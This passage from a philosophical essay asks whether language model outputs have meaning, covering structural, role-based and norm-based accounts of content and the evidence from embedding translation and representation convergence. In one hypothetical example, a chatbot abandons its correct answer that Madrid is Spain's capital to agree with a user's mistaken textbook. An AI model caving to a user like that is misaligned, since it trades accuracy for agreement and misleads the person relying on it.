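The obvious reply is that $S$ is only a list of pairs of spoons. If the relation had to be a genuine one, such as the distance between two places, the spoons would no longer fit.

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) answers Newman along these lines. He points out that researchers compare a model's vectors by a fixed measure, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. He also requires a model's representation of the world to consist of relations that people can interpret, such as distance in time or one thing being a kind of another.

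The cosine restricts only the relations among vectors, whereas Newman's objection relies on inventing relations among things. Requiring those relations to be interpretable does restrict them, but it relies on concepts that people already have, so structure alone doesn't determine meaning. David Lewis's natural properties could provide the restriction without relying on people's concepts, for anyone who accepts that some relations are more natural than others.

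With the relations restricted in some such way, structure can rule out many reinterpretations. Any that remain must be symmetries, meaning rearrangements that preserve those relations. A square has eight symmetries, so you can't work out which corner is which from the distances between them. A quadrilateral whose sides and diagonals all have different lengths has only one, which leaves every corner in place. Cities are more like this quadrilateral. Lisbon is about 500 kilometres from Madrid and about 1,450 from Paris, so exchanging Madrid and Paris changes their distances from Lisbon.

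Role accounts work even better for numbers. If "comes straight after" keeps its usual meaning, we can't swap what "7" and "8" refer to, because "8 comes straight after 7" would become false. Causal accounts could not rule out this swap. But the role theorist still has to explain how a finite system's use of "comes straight after" extends to numbers it will never handle, which is Kripke's problem again.

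### Translating vectors without a dictionary

If the world's structure is irregular enough, two systems that learn about it separately should arrange their vectors similarly, and someone should be able to match one system's vectors to the other's by their arrangement alone. Søgaard (2022), whose work Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, claimed that the arrangement is "near isomorphic", or almost the same, across languages and even across perceptual and physical spaces.

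In the early evidence Søgaard describes, researchers lined up the word vectors of two languages using a few known translations, such as the numbers from 1 to 50, and could then read off translations of other words. Later they managed without any known translations. They trained one network to convert one language's vectors into imitations of the other's, and a second network to distinguish the imitations from the real vectors, until the second could no longer do so.

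Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did something similar for whole passages. They used embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. They trained a translator on a million vectors from each of two models, using different passages for each model. Training rewarded the translator for producing vectors that looked like the target model's own, for returning the original vector when translating there and back, and for keeping similar vectors similar after translation.

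They then tested it on new passages. For each translated vector, they ranked 8,192 candidates by closeness and checked the rank of the target model's vector for the same passage. Random guessing would rank the correct vector about 4,096th on average.

| Translation | Right vector came first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Stella to GTR | 100% | 1.1 |
| GTE to GTR | 91% | 2.6 |
| E5 to GTR | 82% | 2.6 |
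| CLIP to Granite | 72% | 4.5 |
| GTE to CLIP | 0% | 3,233 |
| GTR to E5, on medical records | 1% | 1,414 |

The first three results are remarkable because the untranslated vectors of these pairs did no better than guessing. The method was much less reliable with CLIP, a model trained partly on images, and with medical records, which differ from the encyclopedia text used to train the translator. It also failed with only 10,000 GTE vectors, though it reached 81 per cent accuracy with 50,000. The main results come from the best of several attempts, and in a separate test on unrelated models, only 3 of 15 attempts from different random starts reached 80 per cent.

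When Jha and colleagues dropped the condition that similar passages stay similar, the translated vectors still pointed in roughly the right direction, with an average cosine of 0.58, but using them to rank the right passages worked no better than guessing. To match passages correctly, the translator had to preserve the relations among them, as a role theorist would predict.

### Pictures and captions

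The models in the first three rows all learned from human writing, so their agreement may reflect how people write. Comparing language models with vision models is a harder test. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reported that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways. They proposed that different kinds of model are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

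Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, re-examined the evidence, which came from 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each image $i$, one finds the $k$ nearest images according to the vision model and the $k$ captions nearest to its own according to the language model. The score is the share of items on both lists:

$$s_i = \frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}.$$

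With $k = 10$, the average score for one pair of models was 0.135, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million items instead of 1,024, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

For example, given a photograph of a car, both models may pick the only other car in a small collection. In a large one, the vision model picks a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. The agreement stayed stable when the researchers let the number of neighbours grow with the collection. So the two kinds of model agree about broad categories but disagree about the details within them. More detailed captions narrowed the gap only up to a length of 100 to 250 words.

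Other work from 2026 disagrees about how much convergence there is.

- *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with untrained versions whose weights were still random. On a measure where 1 means the same arrangement, the untrained models scored 0.864 and the trained ones 0.612. Some of the similarity must therefore come from shared design.
- *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the usual measures for the size of the networks. As Koepke and colleagues report it, most of the evidence for global convergence disappeared, but items still had similar neighbours. They add that neighbours in so small a collection are again a matter of broad categories.
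- *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but accepts that there is no consensus on what the models converge to.

The details of a structure matter most to a role theorist. A structure that only separates cities from cars and dogs has a vast number of symmetries, because swapping any two cities leaves it unchanged. If text and images share only that structure, it can't show that "Madrid" is about Madrid rather than Paris.

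### From a match to a city

If a language model and a vision model matched perfectly, the vector for "Madrid" would line up with the vectors for photographs of Madrid. Søgaard calls this weak referential semantics, in which words refer to items in another representation of the world, and distinguishes it from strong referential semantics, which would connect words with the world itself. He claims that the evidence supports at least the weak kind.

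The weak kind isn't enough for the strong kind, because something also has to make the vision model's vectors about the city. The light that reached the cameras could do that, but then the explanation is partly causal. In a related criticism, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a better account of what fixes content, the Platonic hypothesis may wrongly count accidental correlations as representation.

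English*, whose speakers call Paris "Madrid", shows that a match and a causal history can give a word different referents. A model trained on their texts has the same weights as one trained on ours, so the perfect match would line up its "Madrid" with photographs of Madrid as well. A causal theorist will say that this is the wrong city. A role theorist can say that the model's internal state represents Madrid, whatever the English* speakers were writing about, because Madrid fits that state's place in the structure without any strange predicates. Both could be right if the causal theorist is speaking of the printed word, which would refer to Paris, and the role theorist is speaking of the model's internal state, which would represent Madrid.

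Søgaard tries to strengthen the link using the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of content. Shea holds that a structural match gives a system's states content if the system relies on the relations among those states and the match directly explains its success. Søgaard cites studies in which language models performed better the more closely their structure matched that of other languages or of databases of facts. Frances Egan objects that deciding what explains a success "directly" involves preferring simple explanations, and she doubts that this preference can determine what a state represents.

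### Søgaard's five positions

Søgaard sorts the debate into five positions by distinguishing inferential semantics, which concerns relations among pieces of text, from referential semantics, which concerns relations between words and things.

1. Models have only syntax. Søgaard attributes this view to Bender and Koller, and to John Searle.
2. Models have inferential but not referential semantics. He puts Piantadosi and Hill here, although they treat reference as an optional part of a word's role.
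3. Models also have referential semantics, because their internal structure matches the world's. This was Søgaard's own earlier view.
4. Models have referential semantics because they belong to chains of communication, as Mandelkern and Linzen argue.
5. Only chatbots have referential semantics, because they learn from people's feedback. Søgaard puts Coelho Mollo and Millière here on the basis of a 2023 paper, but their 2026 version also allows some pre-trained states to refer.

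He suspects there is little real disagreement between the first two positions, since models plainly draw inferences they haven't memorised. He now holds a sixth position, that models have both kinds of semantics and that both structure and history contribute to reference. He thinks structure matters more for words like "red", and chains of communication matter more for names.

He also argues that models must have more than inferential semantics, because otherwise nobody could have extracted bilingual dictionaries from their vectors without using known translations. This doesn't follow, because Spanish and English speakers draw similar inferences with "perro" and "dog", so the two words should occupy similar places in their languages' networks even if those networks consist only of inferences.

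In a better argument, he compares two models that start from different random weights and train on the same text. The text mentions a door only in the sentence "Benny slams the door." One model learns to predict "door" from "slams", and the other from "Benny". Their words have the same history, yet the first model seems to understand "door" better. A role theory can explain this difference, but a theory that mentions only the history can't.

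### Roles that contain mistakes

A role theorist would like to call the second model's link between "Benny" and "door" a mistake, but that link is part of the model's role for "door". Likewise, a model that infers "It is blind" from "It is a bat" uses "bat" in a slightly different role from a zoologist's. If every inference contributes to meaning, the model means something slightly different by "bat", and "Bats are blind" may be true in its sense. Each further round of training would also slightly change the meaning of nearly every word, because it changes some of the connections.

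Piantadosi and Hill can accept the gradual changes because they think meaning comes in degrees, and a model's roles can be close to people's without being identical. But closeness doesn't determine which differences are errors. To say that the model is wrong about bats, a role theorist has to separate the inferences that give "bat" its meaning from those that express beliefs about bats, and Quine doubted that anyone could do this. How often people draw an inference doesn't determine which kind it is, since a false belief can be very common. Some philosophers therefore say that a word gets its meaning from the inferences speakers ought to draw.

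## Practice accounts: meaning from norms that speakers hold one another to

Besides drawing inferences, speakers correct one another, ask for reasons, and stop relying on people who can't give any. According to practice accounts, words get their meaning from this activity, because it makes some uses of a word right and others wrong. On this view, the meaning of a model's output depends mainly on the people who interact with it, and perhaps on whether the model can take part in the activity too.

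### When people may say that someone means addition

Kripke accepted his sceptic's conclusion that no fact about a speaker herself makes her "plus" mean addition. He then asked, on Wittgenstein's behalf, when other people may say that she means addition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his answer is that they may say so if her sums agree with theirs often enough, especially the easy ones, and if her mistakes look like slips in a familiar procedure. An answer of 5 to 68 + 57 would count against her. Such remarks are useful because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as he does.

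This solution compares a person with a community, but Kripke didn't conclude from it that Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, follows no rules. He said that when we think of Crusoe as following rules, we take him into our community and apply our own criteria to him. People could treat a language model the same way. If a chatbot gets easy sums right and its mistakes in long ones look like slips, it passes Kripke's test, and people may say that it means addition by "+".

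On the usual reading of Kripke, though, "She means addition" doesn't state a fact about her or anyone else. People may say it of her, or of a model, but no fact makes addition the one correct interpretation. So Kripke's solution explains why talk of meaning is useful, but it doesn't give anyone's words a determinate meaning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that even this modest position is unstable. A sentence that doesn't state a fact still has conditions for its correct use. For example, Glenn uses "Let's write a fugue!" correctly if he plans to write a fugue. The sceptic can propose a different condition, on which Glenn must plan to write a fugue before a certain date and a novel from then on. Everything Glenn has done so far may fit both conditions. The sceptic can also propose rival conditions for saying "She means addition". To rule out the rivals, we need some fact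 about Glenn or his community, and Kripke's solution began by giving up on facts of that kind.

### Keeping score

In his 1994 book *Making It Explicit*, Robert Brandom explains meaning in terms of norms. In his view, to assert something is to commit oneself to whatever follows from it and to giving reasons for it if challenged. A speaker who has good enough reasons is entitled to her claim, and others may repeat it on her authority. Each participant keeps score of what the others are committed and entitled to, and the score changes with every assertion, challenge and withdrawal.

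The content of a sentence is its role in this scorekeeping. It consists of what asserting the sentence commits a speaker to, what would entitle her to assert it, and which other claims it rules out. Many of the inferences involved don't follow by logic alone. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* gives the example of someone who has twenty dollars and infers that she can buy a twenty-dollar paperback. A logician would add premises about a bookshop within reach, but ordinary speakers accept the inference without them.

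Content depends on what speakers ought to infer, so "blind" needn't be part of what "bat" means, no matter how many people think bats are blind. A person can also have commitments she doesn't recognise. Suppose a man says that the host of the 1992 Summer Olympics is the capital of Spain. A listener who knows that Barcelona was the host will count him as committed to the claim that Barcelona is the capital, even if he would deny it.

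Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Spain and it prints "Madrid". She can record a commitment that Madrid is the capital, which rules out Barcelona. If she has no reason for doubt, she will probably treat the chatbot as entitled to the answer. When she asks why she should believe it, the chatbot prints that the Spanish constitution names Madrid as the capital, and she records a second commitment, about the constitution. If she accepts this reason, the chatbot keeps its entitlement to "Madrid" and she can pass the answer on.

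Next she objects that her textbook gives Barcelona, and the chatbot prints an apology and changes its answer to match. She can cross out Madrid and write in Barcelona. But the new output doesn't retract the claim about the constitution, which conflicts with the new answer, and a person who had said these things would owe her an explanation.

The user can keep this score whether or not the chatbot has any obligations to her, much as a spectator can record a chess program's moves. Her score gives "Madrid" a role, and therefore a content, in her dealings with the chatbot. But Brandom describes a practice in which participants keep score on each other, and it is less clear that the chatbot keeps score on her.

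### From following a pattern to taking part

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, uses a captioning program to distinguish conforming to a norm from participating in one. The program is trained to print "There is a tiger" when given a picture of a tiger. If it does so reliably, its outputs conform to a norm of English. A speaker who participates in the norm can also use it as a reason, ask others for their reasons, and argue about whether the norm applies. If someone objects that the animal is a leopard, she can point out that it has stripes, not spots.

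People also argue about the norms themselves. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables rather than fruit for tax purposes. Smaller repairs are common. Schlangen cites a study of several languages in which somebody tried to fix a problem of understanding about every 1.4 minutes. Another study found that about half of what children between 12 and 18 months tried to say led to some kind of repair. So children encounter correction almost as soon as they start to talk, long before they could state a rule.

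Schlangen, writing before ChatGPT appeared, thought that the language systems of the time could only conform to norms. He said a system would come closer to meaningful language if it kept a coherent set of norms, used them to explain itself, and reacted to corrections. Today's chatbots do offer explanations and react to corrections, but the one that withdrew its claim about Madrid and kept its claim about the constitution was not very coherent. If these were the only requirements, participation would be a matter of degree, and engineers could bring models closer to it.

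Schlangen also requires that a speaker be able to "suffer the consequences" of a claim that turns out to be unwarranted. A program can't do this, so he says the organisation that deploys it must take responsibility for its commitments.

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, makes a similar distinction between being sensitive to norms and being responsible under them. If a user tells a chatbot that the capital of Australia is Canberra and not Sydney, it apologises and uses "Canberra" for the rest of the conversation. In a new conversation it may print "Sydney" again. Leighton concludes that the chatbot adjusted to the correction but never recognised a mistake as its own. The example doesn't fully support his conclusion, since a man with severe amnesia would also forget the correction, and he still means something by what he says. But Leighton's main point is that responsibility requires being aware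 of oneself as having made a claim. He doesn't think a better memory would solve this problem, because a system can find an old statement in a file without standing by it.

According to Enzo Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication*, no behaviour could show that a model participates in the practice. On this view, taking on a commitment means occupying a position in which other people can challenge you, penalise you and withdraw your entitlements. In conversations with chatbots, only people decide whether an answer is correct and bear responsibility for relying on it. More capable models would make this easier to forget, but they wouldn't change it.

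The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position, and they might not need to give it a mind first. A company isn't conscious, but it can make promises, and a court can make it pay when it breaks them. A company does act through its employees, whereas nobody at an AI company chooses the words of a particular answer. Still, the example suggests that something can be answerable without being conscious. If participation is a position that people confer, then whether models participate depends partly on what people decide.

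### Brandom on artificial intelligence

Brandom's own discussion of machines concentrates on abilities. In *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, Brandom (2007) asks what one must do to count as saying something, and whether one can describe this activity in other terms. He thinks the interesting claim about artificial intelligence is that an algorithm could combine simple abilities, which things that can't speak also have, into the ability to speak.

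Brandom doubted this because of what speakers do when they change their minds. Nearly every new belief alters countless others. If a brown-eyed mayor of Madrid replaces a blue-eyed one, for example, every brown-eyed person in Spain comes to have the same colour eyes as the mayor. A speaker has to ignore almost all such changes and still notice the few that matter. He thought that people might acquire this ability through training without its breaking down into simpler steps.

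Language models make the question more concrete than it was in 2007. Training a model resembles training a person more than writing a program by hand does, but the trained model runs an algorithm that adds and multiplies numbers, which doesn't require the ability to speak. So if a model can do everything a speaker does, speaking breaks down into simpler steps. The chatbot that changed its answer about Spain but not its claim about the constitution failed at the sort of updating that worried Brandom. But models often make such updates correctly, so his doubt is a weaker reason to exclude them as participants than it once was. Someone who defines participation by position rather than ability will reply that the updates don't matter.

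### Whether a reward can be a reason

Reto Gubelmann argues that fine-tuning already places models under linguistic norms. According to Floridi, Jia and Tohmé's *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), he holds that training on human feedback involves models in practices with rules for using words. Wittgenstein connected meaning with use, so Gubelmann concludes that models' words have meaning in that sense.

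Floridi and colleagues answer that people use models within such practices, but models don't participate in them. A person who hears "That's wrong, because the constitution names Madrid" understands the correction as a reason, can consider whether to accept it, and is responsible for the answer. None of this is true of a model when raters dislike its answer and the training program changes some of its weights.

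It's true that rewarding a model doesn't give it a reason. A number in a training program doesn't explain what was wrong with an answer, and changing weights to raise the number isn't agreeing with anyone. But the same could be true of a toddler who says "dog" more often because her parents smile when she does, and she still learns to give reasons later. So how a model was trained doesn't settle what it can do afterward. Once training is over, users object to answers in words rather than with rewards, and the model's next answer depends on the content of the objection.

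Floridi and colleagues also hold that Brandom's commitments presuppose conscious agency and mental states, but this reading of him is disputable. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Yuzuki Arai and Sho Tsugawa point out that Brandom explains mental content in terms of public language, not the other way round. If so, one can't require that a model have thoughts before asking whether it has commitments. They admit, though, that Brandom reserves the use of concepts for rational beings, and that it is unclear whether models qualify.

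Arai and Tsugawa argue that language models support Brandom's theory because they handle language through inference, without representing an outside world. Programmers wrote rules of logic into older language programs. A language model starts without such rules, but it learns from text to infer "It is a fruit" from "It is an apple". It learns such patterns whether or not they match the world. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in its training text with "Apples are rainbow-coloured", it would presumably learn that instead.

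This evidence supports the theory only weakly. It shows that a system can learn many inferences from text without anyone writing down the rules, but a causal theorist can agree and add that "apple" refers to apples because the people who wrote the text had interacted with apples. The evidence also covers only the inferences a model tends to make, and Brandom's theory is about those that speakers ought to make.

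To supply the "ought", Arai and Tsugawa treat raters' negative feedback as a kind of sanction. They say that truth, for a chatbot, depends on consensus between it and the people it interacts with. On this view, if every rater believed that bats were blind, the chatbot would be correct to print "Bats are blind". To avoid this result, Brandom distinguishes what people treat as correct from what is correct, so that a whole community can be wrong about bats.

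### Outputs that people hold to their norms

Much of this dispute concerns whether models are participants. Two claims are easy to confuse here:

- **Participation.** A thing means something by a sentence only if it takes part in the practice and the norms of the practice bind it.
- **Public meaning.** A sentence has a meaning if the participants hold it to their norms, whatever produced it.

The first is about speaker meaning and the second is about conventional meaning. Someone can accept both and say that when a chatbot prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its usual meaning even though the chatbot means nothing by it. The norms bind the people who read the sentence, pass it on, or offer it to their customers, and need not bind the chatbot.

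In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after the airline's chatbot told a passenger about a bereavement refund that the company's policy didn't allow. Floridi and colleagues cite the case as an example of a false output. It also illustrates how people can hold an output to the norms of English without treating its source as a speaker. The passenger relied on the ordinary meaning of the chatbot's words, and the airline had to pay compensation.

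Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that this was only ersatz meaning, since a company that misleads its customers may owe them money even if it misled them with something meaningless. But the passenger took the words as the airline's statement of its policy, and the tribunal agreed that he could. He wasn't pretending that the chatbot was an English speaker in order to get some use out of its text. The case doesn't settle the disagreement, because a practice theorist will say that this is enough for a sentence to have public meaning, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye will say that intentions are missing.

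Leighton defends a version of the claim about public meaning. He compares a model's outputs to maps, which have content although they have no intentions. He calls the outputs "commitment-apt", meaning that they can serve as claims in a conversation even if the model makes no commitment. But he thinks people can give a string meaning by treating it as a statement about the world only if they are entitled to treat it that way. This requires that others can challenge the statement, that people withdraw it when it proves wrong, and that observation can count against it. For instance, someone who relies on "The train arrives at 3 p.m." should reconsider it if no train has arrived by 3:15.

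These conditions help distinguish chatbots from the ants whose trail spells a sentence about Peano. People consult chatbots about the history of logic and complain when their answers are false, but they don't do this with ants. If ants regularly spelled out true and relevant English sentences, people might begin to rely on them, and the trails could then acquire public meaning. This is easier to accept if one imagines depending on the ants every day for train times.

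Public meaning can't require that somebody read each output. *Asymmetric Communication* says that an output no human reads has no standing in communication. But suppose a model writes "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" to a file that nobody opens for a year. It would be odd if the sentence became false only when someone opened the file. A practice theorist can say that the norms of English apply to the sentence from the start, as a speed limit applies at night when no police are on the road. On this view, the sentence's meaning depends on how people would be right to treat it, whether or not anyone has done so yet.

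### Cities, rabbits and sums

Even if people's norms give outputs a public meaning, that meaning is only as determinate as the norms. Some norms are quite determinate. For Brandom, the rules for a word include what people ought to say in response to what they see. Speakers of English ought to say "This is Madrid" in Madrid, while speakers of English*, who call Paris "Madrid", ought to say it in Paris, provided that "this" works the same way in both languages. So the two communities have different norms even if they write the same atlases, and the same output has a different public meaning in each.

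Arai and Tsugawa note that a text-only model has no such responses to its surroundings, so its own use of words can't reproduce that difference. The claim about public meaning doesn't require it to, because the people who hold the model's outputs to their norms can travel to Madrid and check.

The word "rabbit" is a harder case, because whenever people ought to say "rabbit" in response to what they see, they also see undetached rabbit parts. Speakers can add norms about counting, so that one ought to say "one rabbit" when a single rabbit is present, however many parts it has. Quine's rival translator will then reinterpret "one" to fit the translation of "rabbit" as "undetached rabbit parts".

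The quus argument applies to communities too, because a community's past corrections of addition are also finite, and they fit a norm of giving the sum and a norm of giving the quus answer equally well. Taking "plus" to stand for whatever function nearly everyone's answers would follow doesn't solve the problem. Kripke warned against reading his solution that way, because it would then be a dispositional theory for a whole community and face some of the same objections as the theory for one person.

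George Wilson, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, reads Kripke as rejecting only the idea that speakers must fix a standard for a word in advance. Wilson thinks that what people mean by a word gets settled as they go on using it. This suits words such as "vegetable", whose meaning a court can settle in a tax case, better than it suits "plus". Most people think that a sum nobody will ever do already has a right answer, but on Wilson's view it is hard to see what could have settled it.

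### Norms all the way down

Brandom replies that the norm for "plus" doesn't consist of past corrections, because people can correct well or badly. A teacher who marks 125 wrong has made a mistake, a colleague can tell her so, and the colleague's remark is itself right or wrong. So an accurate description of the practice has to mention what people ought to correct, not just what they have corrected. Brandom describes the practice as "norms all the way down," meaning that no layer of it can be fully described without norms.

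If he is right, the sceptic was wrong to assume that the norm had to be constructed from a finite list of events. It can be true that people ought to give the sum of any two numbers even though they have added only a few pairs.

But the reply doesn't explain why people ought to give the sum and not the quum. The teacher's marks, the colleague's remarks and everybody's comments on those remarks are all finite in number, and they all fit a practice in which people ought to give, approve and defend the quum. Brandom can say only that ours isn't that practice. Kripke called it desperate to say that meaning addition is a basic state that nothing else explains. Brandom's answer is very close to that view, except that the basic state now belongs to a practice instead of a person.

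A defender can answer that Brandom set out to explain how the content of sentences depends on norms, not to explain norms in other terms, and that any explanation must take something as given. That is fair, and his theory explains a good deal about how claims, reasons and challenges fit together. But it explains what makes "+" in an output stand for addition only by appealing to a norm of adding, which it assumes is already determinate.

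### Dispositions to correct

Brandom denies that the norms can be explained as nothing more than people's dispositions to correct one another, because that explanation loses the distinction between what people do and what they ought to do. Arai and Tsugawa think a distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart can help. People inside a practice treat its rules as reasons, while an observer outside it can describe the same practice as a pattern of behaviour in which certain acts regularly bring certain responses. For a chatbot, the pattern would consist of ratings and weight changes, all of which an engineer could describe in physical terms.

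Even if the observer's description covers all the behaviour, it determines what "+" means only if it also determines which answers are correct. A description that doesn't do this leaves out something about the norm. But if it does, the account has become dispositional, and the "ought" no longer explains anything.

A dispositional account based on a community is still better than one based on a single person. If only a person's own dispositions count, someone who reliably answers 10 to 6 + 5 has made no mistake. On the community account, 10 is wrong because her neighbours are disposed to correct her. In the same way, users' dispositions to reject "68 + 57 = 115" could make it a mistake even when a model prints it every time. But a mistake that nearly everyone would make and defend would still be correct on this account.

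The community's dispositions also cover only finitely many cases. Simon Blackburn suggested that a disposition can extend to cases no one could ever test. A glass on earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps people are likewise disposed to give the sum of numbers too large for them to read. Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same kind of glass, whereas a person would need a brain the size of the universe to handle such numbers. With that brain she might also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but this doesn't mean she has the potential to beat him now. A community of billions with computers can add longer numbers than she can, but some numbers are too long for the community as well.

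Reducing norms to dispositions would also make it harder to exclude models from the practice. Chatbots correct users' sums and spelling, and Arai and Tsugawa describe training in which one model rates another's answers and no person takes part. If norms are only dispositions to correct, a critic must explain why a person's disposition to cross out 115 helps to set the standard and a model's doesn't. The usual reason is that people are answerable for their corrections and models aren't. But being answerable is a normative status, so a critic who relies on it leaves some norms unreduced and again faces Brandom's problem of explaining them.
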